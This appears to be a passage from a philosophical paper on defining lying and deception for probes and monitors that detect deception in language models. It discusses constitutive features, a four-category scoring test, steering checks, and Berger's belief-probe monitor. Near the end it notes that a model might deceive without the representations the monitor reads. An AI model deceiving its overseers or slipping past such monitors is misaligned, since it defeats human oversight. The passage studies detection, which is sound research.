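A feature may predict a concept perfectly in every setting without being part of it. In a survey of healthy vertebrates, "has kidneys" would identify the animals with hearts in every country and every species, but having kidneys isn't part of what it is to have a heart. A patient who has lost both kidneys still has a heart, and we would know that the two are distinct even if no such patient had ever existed.

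By the same reasoning, a single clear case of a lie told under orders shows that disobedience isn't part of lying, however rare such lies are in the data. This is why philosophers such as Fallis test definitions with hypothetical cases. Their judgments about these cases can be wrong, as Fallis accepts, but more transcripts of disobedient liars wouldn't help correct them.

A constitutive feature can also be a poor predictor. By Berger's account, Mr. Bronston didn't commit perjury, because his statement was true. Falsity is part of perjury on this account, even if intent to mislead predicts a witness's behavior much better. If removing falsity from a direction made it transfer better, the direction might be more useful to an investigator, but it would no longer be a direction for perjury.

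A defender of the cluster view could answer that perjury is a special case because lawmakers define it. Scientists discovered what makes something aluminium, and ordinary opinion has little authority there. The disagreement is about whether lying is more like perjury or aluminium. Arico and Fallis argue that ordinary usage is a good place to start with lying, because lying is a feature of the social world, though they agree that asking people for intuitions about aluminium wouldn't help. Boyd would leave more room for discovery, even with social kinds.

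Ordinary usage seems the better guide to what counts as lying if a developer wants to tell the public that a model doesn't lie, since people will understand the word in its usual sense. For an internal monitor, predictive value may matter more than matching that usual sense. The developer can then drop falsity if that helps catch dangerous behaviour, and call the result a direction for intent to mislead.

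### The model's concept and ours

These arguments concern the human concepts of lying and deception, but a language model may group statements differently. It might represent lies and misleading truths in the same way, or it might represent whether an answer is correct and have nothing that corresponds to intent. Which features belong to the model's own grouping is an empirical question, and tests in new settings can help answer it without settling what "lie" means in English.

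To test which features are constitutive, the researcher should report the average score for each of the four kinds of statement instead of a single AUROC. The difference between misleading truths and honest truths shows how much intent affects the score when the statement is true. The difference between honest mistakes and honest truths shows how much falsity affects the score when the speaker is honest. If lies score higher than the sum of these two effects would predict, the direction also responds to the combination of intent and falsity.

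If the averages are 0 for honest truths, 1 for misleading truths, 1 for honest mistakes and 2 for lies, the direction responds equally to intent and falsity, and their effects add up. If the averages are 0, 0, 0 and 2, it responds only when both are present, as a direction for lying in the dictionary sense should. Researchers who disagree about the right label could still agree on these numbers, provided they agreed on how to recognise intent.

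Even a stable pattern of scores may not describe what the model uses. For example, Ying and colleagues' general truth direction classified statements well but didn't steer the model toward correct answers. To show that a direction represents the model's own concept, researchers would also need to change the model's activations along it and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

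Berger proposes to look for the parts of deception separately. One probe would read what the model represents as true, and another what it represents its listener as believing. A monitor could then flag any reply that the model represents as giving the listener a false belief. This rule would cover both ordinary lies and Mr. Bronston's answer. The researcher would have to write the definition of deception into the rule instead of relying on a probe to learn it from labelled examples. Berger cautions that the approach depends on these representations playing the causal role that beliefs play in people. If the model can deceive without them, intervening on them may not stop the deception.
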